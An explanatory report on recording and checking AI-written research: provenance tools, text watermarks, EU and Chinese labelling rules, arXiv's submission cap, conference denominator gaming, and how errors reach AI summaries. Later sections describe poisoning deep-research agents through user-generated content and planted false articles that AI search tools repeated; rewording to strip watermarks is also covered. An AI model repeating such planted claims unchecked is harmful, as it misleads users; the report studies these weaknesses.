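**The search for earlier work.** This entry holds the searching agent's log and the closest earlier results it found.

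If a paper states which model was used and when, readers can look for that model's known weaknesses. If it includes the prompts, they can also see whether somebody supplied the key idea or told the agent which conclusion to reach. The work is rarely done by people alone or by AI alone. Until September, Epoch AI credited a solution to AI only if the AI had worked without any human help, and otherwise credited people. It then added a "human + AI" label, because people were steering models to solutions that those people would probably not have found without AI.

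**The number of attempts.** OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* called the company's August results "a selection". Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. Willison understood the successes to have cost just under 2,000 dollars each, while noze gives about 2,000 dollars for all ten. An entry for attempts should therefore give the budget and what it covers. Epoch AI's is a good model: four runs on each problem, each limited to one million output tokens.

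After publication, old versions should stay available, with the date and reason for each change. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues counted 14 repaired proofs in addition to the three that OpenAI had withdrawn, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. By 18 October, a catalogue described by EconoTimes listed 719 manuscripts, which is 722 minus three withdrawals. A check applies only to the version of a claim that was checked, so if the claim changes, its status should lapse until somebody repeats the check.

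A record of this kind leaves out much of what makes a paper worth reading. Lehalle (2026) argues in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* that a paper conveys why its authors chose the problem and how their reasoning fits together. Authors point out the weak links that keep the result from being stronger and the strong ones that others can reuse. A line naming the weakest step would be useful in the record, since First Proof's referees found that AI solutions tend to hurry past the hardest part. Even if the agent picks the wrong step, a reviewer will know where to start.

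### The record for the certified bounds

In a minimisation problem, a lower bound is a number that the best possible answer cannot go below. The agents' draft on certified lower bounds uses 289 problems from MINLPLib, a public library of test problems. The table fills in the record from Gusev and Bernal Neira's account and marks what is still missing.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agents' method gives a certified lower bound for 203 of 289 test problems |
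| Assumptions | Each problem meets the method's conditions on domains and curvature, and the checking program enforces those conditions |
| Check and result | A separate program replayed the certificates and accepted 203, after agents had audited and repaired the checking procedure |
| Formal proof | The corpus inventory lists the Lean work as done; the two researchers had not yet compared the formal statement with the draft |
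| Human review | *To add:* whether this draft is in the part of the corpus that the two researchers read |
| Earlier work | The draft builds on an existing type of certificate and claims a different way of checking it. *To add:* search terms and date |
| Model and date | No model named for this result; GPT-6 Astra did most of the work in the corpus as a whole. Version of 25 September 2026, commit 84c6be7 |
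| Prompts | General instructions to make progress in the field, review every result, write papers and prove results in Lean; no scientific ideas from people |
| Attempts | 289 problems, of which 86 have no certificate. *To add:* other methods that the agents tried and abandoned |
| Changes | First count 269, withdrawn after an agent audit; 188 of the old bounds passed the repaired check; a new campaign certified 203 |

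The last row needs careful wording. The audit found that the checking program had not enforced some conditions on domains and curvature, and that some steps in supposedly exact arithmetic were off by up to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Errors that small rarely matter in engineering, but an exact certificate is supposed to contain none. The 81 bounds that failed the recheck may still be correct, so their status should be "certificate invalid, bound unconfirmed" rather than "wrong".

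The count of 203 comes from a new campaign, so it is not simply the 188 surviving bounds plus 15 repaired ones. Anyone using the bound for one problem needs to know whether that problem is among the 203, so the best record would have 289 entries, with the total calculated from them.

The agents handled the correction well. They replayed every old certificate, withdrew the first claim and kept the old files, without which nobody could now reconstruct what happened. According to the draft, exact audits also found that an external checking program had accepted invalid proofs. This claim needs its own record because it concerns somebody else's software.

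### Tools that can hold the record

Several existing tools can store this information or attach it to a file. They prove different things, and none proves that a result is correct.

| Tool | How it works | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository history (Git) | Each saved version has an identifier calculated from its files and from the previous version | The files match the version with that identifier | The author and date, which the person saving the version can set freely |
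| W3C PROV | A standard vocabulary for describing which people, programs and files produced a result | Nothing by itself | Whether the description is true |
| RO-Crate | A folder of research files with a machine-readable list of its contents and how they relate | Nothing by itself | Whether the list is accurate and complete |
| Nanopublication | One claim in a formal vocabulary, with its origin and its publisher | With a content-based identifier, that nobody has altered it | Whether the claim is true |
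| C2PA | A signed statement tied to one exact file | The holder of a particular key signed the statement, and the file has not changed since | Whether the signed statement is true |
| Text watermark | A statistical pattern in the choice of words | That a particular model very probably produced the wording | Who found the result and who checked it |

Git is well suited to recording the history of changes because altering an old version changes the identifiers of all later ones. The owner can still replace the whole history, and outsiders will notice only if they have kept a copy or an identifier. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave the commit number in their paper, which made such a replacement easy to detect.

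PROV is most useful when a check turns out to be faulty. If every bound has a link to the version of the program that accepted it, one query finds all the bounds that need rechecking. RO-Crate can keep those links together with the code, certificates and logs. Nanopublications come closest to giving a single claim a status, because anyone can publish a new one that supports, disputes or replaces an earlier one. They work less well for a theorem that takes half a page to state.

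Preprint servers may eventually do some of this for authors. *Preprints as research record* (Stein, 2026) describes a plan by openRxiv, which runs the biology and medicine servers bioRxiv and medRxiv. openRxiv wants to turn the preprint into a structured record that links the text to its data, code, reviews, provenance and signals of trust.

### What happens when someone rewords the text

The first five tools in the table attach information to files or identifiers. If a blogger rewords the bounds, nothing connects the new sentence to the repository or its records unless the blogger adds a link. The C2PA signature stays with the original file. It can show that a copy has been altered, but it cannot be used to find the claim in a different document.

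Only a watermark is in the words themselves. In a common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each new word, and makes the model slightly prefer one half. Anyone with the key can later count the preferred words. If a text has *T* words and *g* of them are preferred, the score is

*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / (√*T* / 2).

In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 will fall in the preferred half by chance. If 140 of a passage's 200 words do, the score is 5.7, which chance would produce less than once in 100 million texts. If someone then rewrites the passage and only a quarter of the pattern survives, the expected number of preferred words drops to 110 and the score to 1.4, which about 8 percent of unmarked texts would reach or exceed.

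According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, researchers proposed watermarks for machine-written text in 2023, and within months others had shown that rewording removes them. Rewording also defeats programs that try to recognise machine-written text without a watermark, and those programs wrongly flag the work of people writing in a second language more often than that of others. Gusev and Bernal Neira also see a deeper problem, which is that a theorem can be stated in any words, so there is nothing in the theorem itself to mark.

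The most practical precaution is to put a claim's verification status in the sentence people are likely to copy. "In the September 2026 version, an agent-built checker accepts bounds for 203 of 289 problems" is clumsier than "Agents certified bounds for 203 of 289 problems", but someone would have to delete words to lose the version date and the fact that agents built the checker. A permanent link beside the claim lets readers find later corrections.

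### Few people volunteer that they used AI

Records depend on people being willing to fill them in honestly. In one experiment cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, about four in five people who used a model to help them write did not disclose it, and a majority opposed mandatory disclosure. They had reason to keep quiet, since in thirteen other experiments people who admitted using AI were trusted less than those who said nothing.

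These experiments compared disclosing AI use with staying silent. They didn't test a detailed record of checks, so they can't show whether readers would trust a note more for listing its checks or less for listing the ones nobody did. But they do show that merely asking people to admit using AI rewards those who ignore the request. Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that no rule requiring proof of a human contribution can be enforced. They would judge results by correctness, novelty, usefulness and checks, and not penalise anyone for saying how a result was produced.

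A yes-or-no statement about AI use is a poor basis for trust because it doesn't show what the AI did. The answer would be yes in all three of the following cases. The statement by the Association for Human Mathematics condemning OpenAI's release appeared on Tao's blog with a note that AI had converted it from another file format. Gubinelli used Claude to edit his language, criticise drafts, check references and draft some sentences, but says the ideas and arguments are his own. In the Purdue corpus, agents chose the problems, solved them and wrote the papers.

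### Labels required by law

The EU's transparency rules for AI-generated content, in Article 50 of the AI Act, have applied since 2 August 2026. One of these rules requires companies that provide AI systems to mark generated text in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it. A later amendment gave systems already on the market a few more months to comply. The rule does not cover tools that only help with standard editing or leave the user's text substantially unchanged.

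The other duty applies to people and organisations that use AI systems professionally, including some outside the EU if the AI's output is used in the EU. If they publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, they must disclose that AI generated it. The Act does not define "matters of public interest". A note about a drug's side effects would very likely count, but a note that improves a constant in optimisation theory might not.

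The disclosure duty does not require a label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Putting a name on an unread paper is therefore not enough. But the Act sets no standard for scientific review, so the absence of an EU label is not evidence that anyone has verified the research. An editor could read a note for tone and legal risk, take responsibility for it and leave out the label without checking any calculations.

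China's labelling rules have applied since 1 September 2025 and cover more kinds of text. Services that generate text must add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. People who post AI-generated content online must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell readers whether content is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated (if only the user says so) or suspected to be AI-generated (if the platform detects signs of it). Nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge the labels.

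A user in China can ask a service for text without the visible label, but the service must then explain the user's duty to label it and must keep a log for at least six months. The Chinese rules have no general exception for text that a person has reviewed. A researcher who checks an agent's note line by line and takes editorial responsibility for it can publish it without a label in the EU, but still has to declare that it is AI-generated when posting it on a Chinese platform.

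## Running an archive that receives machine-written papers

OpenAI put its manuscripts on GitHub, but researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science mostly look for new work on arXiv. A paper there has a date and a permanent address. It also has a little credibility, because a volunteer glanced at it before it appeared. The number of papers these volunteers receive has doubled in two years.

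### From upload to announcement

An author who is new to arXiv needs an endorsement from an established author before submitting. The author then uploads the paper, reports any significant use of AI and takes full responsibility for the contents, including whatever a model wrote. arXiv does not accept an AI system as an author.

Next, a volunteer moderator with an advanced degree in the field decides whether the paper is in the right category, meets basic scholarly standards and would interest other researchers. The moderator can move it to another category or decline it, but does not peer-review it or give the authors comments. A paper becomes part of the permanent record once arXiv announces it. arXiv can later withdraw a paper that breaks the rules, but will consider removing one completely only if the submitter had no right to license it.

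The Purdue draft on certified bounds shows how little a moderator can be expected to catch. A version claiming 269 certified bounds would have looked just like the corrected version with 203, since both are on topic, tidy and backed by code. Telling them apart took an audit of the checking program. The rule on responsibility doesn't help much either, because arXiv has no way to know whether an author who accepts responsibility for a paper has read it.

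Moderators could once work quickly because bad papers usually looked bad. According to the research institute Data & Society, they used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day, but now face papers that have polished grammar and plenty of citations yet turn out to be meaningless when read carefully. One person it interviewed suggested that good prose, which reviewers half-consciously take as a sign of good work, could now be a sign of bad work. arXiv's rejection rates were low and stable for years but have climbed sharply since 2023.

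The extra time each paper takes to read matters more than the number of papers. Suppose a moderator needs one minute to skim an abstract and ten to read enough of a paper to see that it has no substance (both figures are guesses). Skimming 40,000 abstracts a month takes about 670 hours, which a few hundred volunteers can manage. Reading each paper for ten minutes takes about 6,700 hours, or 42 people working full time.

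### Forty thousand papers in a month

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's figures for September in three different years. Data & Society gives an approximate figure for 2025.

| Month | Submissions | Average growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 | 26% |
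| September 2026 | 40,363 | 55% |

The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or more than one for every five papers. Submissions to cs.AI, the artificial intelligence category, grew more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026, while those to other categories roughly doubled, as 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Gault (2026), at 404 Media, applied the sixfold rise to all of computer science, a much larger area. The rise in cs.AI doesn't measure machine-written papers, since more people now study AI.

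arXiv has three complaints about what it receives. It sees more thin papers of narrow scope, more "salami" papers, in which researchers slice one study into several articles, and more dense papers written by AI. It does not object to AI as such, provided that authors disclose it and the research meets the usual standards. How little effort a bad paper can now take is clear from an example that 闻乐 repeats from *Nature*: the researcher Raphael Wimmer used an AI tool called Prism to write up an experiment he had never carried out, and it took 54 seconds.

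Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement that a small group of authors submits many low-quality papers and takes up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers can wait days or weeks.

### The cap of 1 October 2026

arXiv used to leave limits to its moderators, who slowed down anyone submitting far more than one person could plausibly write. Boboris explains that AI has made it hard to say how much that is. Since 1 October 2026, everyone has had the same limit of two new submissions per calendar month. An older rule, in force since 2024, allows each person no more than three active submissions at any time.

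A rejected paper counts toward arXiv's two-paper limit, because a moderator had to read it, but a paper that the submitter deletes before its announcement does not. The limit covers all categories combined. Each paper counts only against the person who submits it, not against its other authors. arXiv offers no exception for conference deadlines and advises people to plan ahead. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) wondered whether new versions of old papers count too. They have a separate limit of one a week after the fifth version.

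arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4 percent more than in September. October has an extra day, so the daily average rose by only about 1 percent, though both months had 22 weekdays. The cap did not bring the total down, but one month is too short to judge it, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

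A monthly cap of two papers per person might not keep submissions down. If 34,000 people submit one paper each in a month and 1,000 people submit six each, the archive receives 40,000 papers. The cap would stop 4,000 of them if nobody changed their behavior. The total would return to 40,000 if the number of submitters grew by about 11 percent, which could take only a few months at recent growth rates. It would return at once if each of the 1,000 heavy submitters found two co-authors with unused submissions, as telescoper expects large collaborations to do.

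The cap limits people who work alone or in pairs under their own names, but a paper mill with fifty accounts could still submit a hundred papers a month. Gusev and Bernal Neira have 22 complete drafts. Between them they could submit four a month, so the last would go in during the sixth month, if arXiv accepted them. By their own estimate, an expert needs three working days to check each draft, so four would take twelve days. The cap happens to slow a two-person team to about the speed at which it could check its own work.

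### Avasthi's objection

Avasthi (2026), a supporter of preprints, attacked the cap in a post the day after it took effect. She says Claude organised the post from her complaints and ideas, and she then revised it. She accepts that arXiv has a hard problem, but objects that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on volunteers' time, and that arXiv is asking researchers to slow down so that it can keep its old way of working.

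She argues that if a small share of authors causes the strain, as arXiv says, arXiv should deal with those authors. The people who will notice the cap are a lab with three papers ready after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters, and anyone facing a deadline. Paper mills can get around the cap by rotating submitters, since arXiv itself tells co-authors to coordinate. Counting rejections gives honest authors a reason to hold back anything a moderator might dislike. arXiv has promised to monitor and adjust the cap but has set no conditions for lifting it.

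Much of this is right, and arXiv concedes part of it by calling the cap a stopgap while it improves its tools. It defends the cap as fair because moderators' time is limited, and without a cap the people who submit most take the largest share of it. The lab with three papers has to hold one back until the next month, but before the cap all three might have waited weeks behind somebody else's junk. The cap harms few honest authors and usually only delays their papers, though a delay can do more harm when a deadline or a claim to priority is at stake.

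Avasthi would rather have machines do the screening. Papers that link their claims to raw data, code, protocols and version histories would go through quickly, and papers without those links would wait for a closer look. Software would check whether the statistics can be recomputed from the data and whether the figures match the data. She believes a record like this takes honest researchers almost no effort to provide and is hard to fake at scale.

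Checking for a trail of code, logs and version histories would catch Wimmer's paper, which had no experiment behind it. It would do less about research by agents, which produce a real trail automatically. The Purdue corpus has a better trail than most human papers, but experts have yet to check most of its claims. Tests of AI reviewers have shown that automated checks also miss errors and raise false alarms, so moderators would still have to handle appeals. A faster process for papers with a working trail still seems worth trying, because it would save time on the emptiest submissions.

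Dietterich's description suggests another remedy that neither side proposes. arXiv could tie each person's submission allowance to their record, lowering it for a few months after a rejection and raising it when papers are accepted. This would leave the lab unaffected and restrict the heavy submitters, at least until they opened new accounts. It would also favour established authors, so beginners would need a reasonable starting allowance.

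### Other ways to filter

arXiv had tried several measures before the cap, and other archives have tried or considered more. Each stops some people it shouldn't.

| Measure | What it catches | Whom it wrongly stops |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on submissions | One person uploading many papers alone | A lab or student with several finished papers |
| Peer review first, for surveys and position papers | Machine-written summaries with no new result | Authors of good surveys, or of arguments that will be out of date by the time a journal replies |
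| Endorsement | Throwaway accounts and people unknown in the field | Independent researchers without contacts |
| Suspension for unchecked AI output | Invented references and leftover chatbot remarks | Possibly a careful author with a careless co-author |
| Detector for machine-written text | Text that a model wrote and nobody reworded | People writing in a second language, and authors who used AI within the rules |
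| Pause on papers about AI | Weak papers on a fashionable topic | Serious researchers who study AI |
| Separate archive for machine-written work | Papers whose authors admit that AI wrote them | Authors of sound results that readers of the main archive will miss |

The peer-review requirement dates from autumn 2025 and covers only computer science. According to The Decoder, arXiv never officially accepted surveys and position papers, but moderators used to let them in at their discretion. arXiv may extend the requirement to other fields if they see similar surges in submissions. The requirement doesn't affect research notes like those from Purdue, which claim new results.

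Endorsement rules became stricter in January 2026. Until then, a new author needed only an academic email address. An endorsement is some evidence of a person's standing in the field, which used to correlate with the ability to write a plausible paper. It isn't evidence that the person has read what their agents wrote, and an established researcher with a swarm of agents doesn't need an endorsement.

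In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, set the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" (CERN Courier, 2026). Such evidence includes citations to papers that do not exist and comments left behind by the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. In a post quoted by Economist Writing Every Day, Sigurðsson said the aim was largely to slow down people who keep sending in bad papers.

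*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that experts on research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Requiring incontrovertible evidence protects honest authors from a ban over a mistyped year. It also makes the rule easy to satisfy, since an agent can confirm in seconds that every cited paper exists. Checking whether a cited paper contains the result takes much longer, and an error there would rarely count as incontrovertible evidence. The ban is still useful against people who did not even glance at their paper, because a moderator can spot such cases quickly.

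A detector for machine-written text would suit arXiv poorly even if it were accurate, because arXiv allows AI-written text that authors disclose. If humans wrote 20,000 of a month's papers and the detector mistakenly flagged 1 percent of them, it would put 200 human-written papers under suspicion. Moderators would have to read those papers more carefully, along with all the correctly flagged ones that break no rule.

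SocArXiv, a social science archive hosted on the OSF platform, turned away papers that tested or proposed AI models or theorised about AI's future for about three months from November 2025, according to its director, Cohen (2026). It still took some empirical research on AI in society, case by case. The pause was meant to relieve moderators, push authors towards other outlets and leave time to write a policy on AI.

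A ban on papers about AI doesn't keep out machine-written papers on other subjects, so an agent's paper on housing could still have gone through SocArXiv's ordinary queue. But SocArXiv had few alternatives. It had no technical means of identifying machine-written papers and no tools to send each paper to a specialist, so all its moderators looked at everything, including each new version of an old paper. Even a small archive can run out of volunteers. SocArXiv accepted 3,162 papers in 2025, which was 20 percent more than the year before but fewer than arXiv receives in three days.

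General repositories such as Zenodo and Figshare hold data, code, slides and documents from every field, so no small group of experts could judge whether each item would interest researchers. They give each deposit a DOI, a permanent identifier that lets people cite the exact item. Journals also use DOIs, so a link to an unread draft can look much like a link to a reviewed article. A repository is a good place to keep the logs and certificates behind a claim, provided that each item's page and metadata show its checking status, as Hahnel's proposal for visible status would require.

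A separate archive for machine-written work would make clear to readers what to expect, and its moderators could ask for things arXiv does not, such as execution logs and the number of attempts. But authors would have to choose to use it, and anyone who wants the credibility of arXiv has a reason not to disclose the use of agents. Papers that people and models produce together are also hard to classify. OpenAI's GitHub collection already functions as a separate archive for one company. Mathematicians read it because the problems were famous, but an unknown author's draft would not get that attention.

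### Junk papers and acceptance rates

arXiv has no quota, so junk papers cost its moderators time but don't take a place from anyone else's paper. Conferences have another weakness, which Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, set out. Many leading conferences in AI accept about the same percentage of papers every year. If somebody submits a large number of papers that are bound to fail, and the percentage stays fixed, the conference has to accept more of the others.

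Suppose a conference receives 10,000 genuine papers and accepts 25 percent, or 2,500. Somebody then adds 5,000 junk papers. A quarter of 15,000 is 3,750, and if reviewers reject all the junk, every one of those places goes to a genuine paper. The chance of acceptance for genuine papers becomes

*α* (1 + *N*ₐ / *N*ₕ) = 0.25 × (1 + 5,000 / 10,000) = 37.5 percent,

where *α* is the fixed rate, *N*ₐ the number of junk papers and *N*ₕ the number of genuine ones. The papers have not improved. The conference has simply accepted another 1,250 that it would otherwise have turned down. If reviewers mistakenly accept 5 percent of the junk, 250 places go to it and the genuine papers' rate is 35 percent.

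Machine-written papers are cheap to produce and submit, but reviewing them takes a lot of time. Shan and colleagues cite an older system that wrote a paper for $2.33, and they estimate that submitting one costs less than a dollar. At those prices, writing and submitting 5,000 papers would cost under $17,000. If each paper needs three reviews of three hours each, a low guess for careful work, reviewers would spend 45,000 hours on them.

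It is less clear whether anyone would gain enough to bother. A group with 20 papers of average quality would expect the junk to raise its acceptances from five to seven or eight, at a cost of nearly 7,000 dollars for each extra one. Its competitors would get almost all of the 1,250 new places for free. The scheme is better value for a group that knows its papers fall just below the usual cut-off. If all 20 of its papers rank there, all 20 get in, at about 830 dollars each. A paper mill that charges authors for acceptance might find that attractive.

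The argument also depends on conferences aiming for a set acceptance rate. As evidence that they do, Shan and colleagues point to how stable the rate is. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, submissions rose from about 6,700 in 2019 to over 30,000 in 2025, yet from 2021 to 2025 the acceptance rate averaged 25.5 percent with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. At AAAI, another AI conference, the standard deviation was 3.2 points. The rate would also be stable if the mix of good and bad papers stayed the same and reviewers applied a constant standard. In that case, adding junk papers would lower the rate without getting any more papers accepted. The NeurIPS figures are stable enough to make a target likely, but they don't prove there is one.

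To test whether an agent could write and submit a paper, Shan and colleagues submitted one and promptly withdrew it. They report no case of anyone using the method to win places. But thousands of people who each submit a weak machine-written paper in the hope of getting lucky will also raise the number of places, even if nobody plans it.

A conference can remove the incentive by fixing the number of places or the standard in advance. With 2,500 places and 15,000 submissions, the published acceptance rate would fall to 16.7 percent and the junk would help nobody. The conference could also exclude from the calculation any papers that editors reject before review, but that would work only for junk that editors recognise. Neither change would save reviewers the 45,000 hours. Conferences would need to limit who can submit and how much to do that, and those limits have the same problems as arXiv's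 cap.

### What mathematicians have asked of AI companies

Archives can set rules for people who need to use them. An AI company with its own website and a large audience doesn't need an archive, so mathematicians have tried to influence the companies through public statements. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, came out of a broad consultation, while the next statement took about a week to produce.

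On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned". Tao, one of the 25, regretted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that there had been no time to consult more widely. The declaration appeared a week after an AI system had solved one of the field's biggest open problems (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). Within another week it had more than 7,000 signatures.

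Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, quotes a letter in which the medallists' main complaint about publication is that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite relevant earlier work. Pachter agrees but notes that the medallists released their own letter in a hurry. He also thinks mathematicians have often failed to put understanding first, and have not taken good care of their students and ideas.

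Others rejected the premise, including Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he replied that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept proofs that no single person can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, and he sees nothing necessarily wrong if it takes many people to interpret a proof by AI. His employer builds such systems, but his example is fair. He does not address the complaint about citations, which a company can fix however understanding is defined. One medallist, Gowers, stayed out of the letter and explained why in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), which Tao also posted on his own blog.

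Less than four weeks after the declaration, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. The advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study made the most far-reaching request, which was to stop testing advanced problems on models outsiders can't use. OpenAI refused. The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the work being done at all, so a company can do little to meet its objection short of not doing the work.

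The mathematician Henry Wilton objected in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that OpenAI named no authors, did not submit the papers to journals, and had not explained how it selected problems or how often its attempts failed. Readers can roughly estimate the overall failure rate from the company's total of about 4,000 problems, but not the rate by field or difficulty. Wilton cares about more than a dozen of the problems on the list and expected that going through the proofs would take months. Another contributor, Roman Sauer, was stunned to find a favourite technique of his, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two quite unrelated problems.

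Archives could help with some of these requests. arXiv already requires named authors who answer for the whole paper, and it could add a field to its submission form for the number of attempts. But it could not easily check the answer, and its moderators have no time to find missing citations in a 199-page proof. Journals could ask for the same information, and they have reviewers who could look at it. None of this would affect a company that publishes only on GitHub, so for now, whether AI companies follow these norms depends on how much they want mathematicians' approval.

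## How an error travels from a web page into search results and AI summaries

If arXiv declines a draft, its author can post it on GitHub, Zenodo or a personal blog the same day. Search engines and chatbots can find it there and repeat its main claim. Several automatic steps lead from the page to an AI summary, and normally none of them checks whether the claim is true.

No published study seems to have followed an agent's research note along this whole path. Researchers have tested parts of it, usually by planting a false claim and looking for it in AI answers. A planted claim is easy to track because the researcher knows it is false and can give it a name that appears nowhere else.

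### What happens to a page after someone posts it

First, the note has to be found by a crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds. The search engine then adds the note to its index, a searchable catalogue of pages. When someone asks a question, a retriever picks the pages that seem most relevant, and a language model writes an answer from them. Engineers call this combination retrieval-augmented generation. Other websites may then copy the claim, researchers may cite it, and AI companies may train new models on all these pages.

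| Stage | What the system or person goes by | Why an unchecked note can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Posting | An account; on arXiv, also a moderator's quick look | Neither depends on whether the result is correct |
| Crawling | Links, feeds and each site's rules for crawlers | Blogs and open repositories usually let crawlers in |
| Indexing | Text, title, date and links from other sites | A wrong note can have all the features of a correct one |
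| Retrieval | How well the page matches the question | A note on a narrow topic may be the best match there is |
| Summarising | A few passages from each page | The warning may be in a passage the model never receives |
| Copying | Whether the topic is new and will attract visitors | Rewriting a claim is quicker than checking it |
| Citing | Title, abstract and place of publication | Some authors cite papers they have not read |
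| Training | Filters for duplicates and poor text | Fluent, original text gets through |

*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research which found that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites containing misinformation do. A chatbot that respects those blocks may therefore draw on less reliable sources.

Retrievers score text by its relevance to the question and do not penalise a wrong figure. BM25, an older method that is still common, scores a page by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words extra weight. Newer neural retrievers turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers and compare the lists.

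Even a clear warning on a page may not reach the model that writes the answer. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) describe three open-source agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. By default, the agents saw only search snippets of about 25 words from Reddit pages, because Reddit blocks simple downloads. When one of the agents, OmniThink, gets a full page, it cuts the text into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three that best match each section of its report. This selection will tend to drop a sentence like "no person has checked this result", because it has little in common with a question about quantum algorithms. A warning in the same sentence as the claim is more likely to reach the model.

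An error is more likely to reach a summary when few pages address the question. Suppose that 50 pages address a question, one of them is wrong, and a summary draws on five chosen at random. The summary will include the wrong page 10 percent of the time. If four other sites copy the error, five of 54 pages are wrong, and the chance that the summary uses at least one of them rises to about 40 percent. If only three pages address the question, the summary will use all three, including any that are wrong. Real retrievers don't choose at random, but few pages discuss a new research result.

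### The Google update that never happened

In *The AI Slop Loop*, Lily Ray describes an error of this kind that she encountered in September 2025. Ray, who advises companies on how to rank in search results, had asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the latest news in her field. Its answer described a "Perspective" update to Google's ranking system. She knew this was wrong because Google had not named such updates for years and already had a search feature called Perspectives. Perplexity cited posts on two marketing agencies' blogs, both of which were AI-generated accounts of an update that had never happened.

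Other websites repeated the story. Seven months later, when Ray published her account in April 2026, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were still explaining how the update had changed search. Further questions could lead a model to answer that there had been no such update, so it apparently had enough information to avoid the mistake in its first answer.

Ray's working theory is that one AI-generated article contains a made-up detail, automated sites scrape and rewrite the article, and the number of apparent sources grows until an AI search engine treats the claim as established. She has not traced the copies one by one, so the order they appeared in is a guess. The theory explains why a false claim with no witness or official announcement could have several citations.

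In January 2026, as a test, Ray published an AI-generated article on her own blog about another Google update that did not exist. She added the detail that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, presented the update as real, although her blog was the only source. When asked about the pizza, AI Overviews connected it to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024, which gave the invented detail a factual background that Ray had not supplied. ChatGPT also repeated the claim, but with a note that it did not match Google's official communications.

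Ray deleted the article after people told her they had seen the story in news feeds and on sites that copy other people's posts. Deleting it could not remove the copies, and the marketing news site PPC Land writes that other pages had already indexed and cited the false information. Ray does not report whether AI Overviews kept repeating the January claim after she took the article down. Her evidence that AI answers can repeat a falsehood for months comes from the September update, whose source pages were still online.

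Her blog has a good reputation in her field, which might have helped. A BBC journalist therefore tried the same thing on his personal site, which had few visitors. He published an article ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews repeated the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not. So a site doesn't need much of a reputation for AI tools to repeat its claims if nobody else has written about the subject.

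Google replied that hardly anyone would search for this, and that answers can be worse in "data voids", or topics with few good pages. It said it was working to stop AI Overviews appearing in such cases. This is a fair defence of how AI Overviews handle popular questions, but it is less reassuring for research, where it is quite normal for only one page to answer a question.

### Whether search systems prefer machine-written text

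AI answers already cite a good deal of machine-written text. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the text of the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. It classed about 16 percent of the pages as AI-generated, with the highest share for questions about the environment. The figure depends on the detector, and it doesn't show how many of the pages were wrong. It also can't show whether the AI tools cite machine-written pages disproportionately, because nobody knows what share of the relevant pages on the web they make up.

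Showing a preference takes a fair comparison, in which a retriever can choose between a human passage and a machine-written one with the same meaning. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, ran this comparison with 13 neural retrievers on 14 collections of text. They looked at the top five results and gave place *i* the weight 1/log₂(1 + *i*), so that first place counts most. The score is

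(weight of human passages − weight of machine-written passages) / total weight.

The score ranges from −1, when all five passages are machine-written, to 1, when all five are human-written. If the first, third and fifth passages are machine-written and the other two are human-written, the score is about −0.28.

Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on questions paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. They scored below zero on all 14 collections, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. DRAGON, one of the five, averaged about −0.10, a moderate tilt that gave machine-written passages 55 percent of the weight and human ones 45 percent. The other eight retrievers had mixed results, and one general-purpose model, BCE, gave clearly more weight to human text on most collections.

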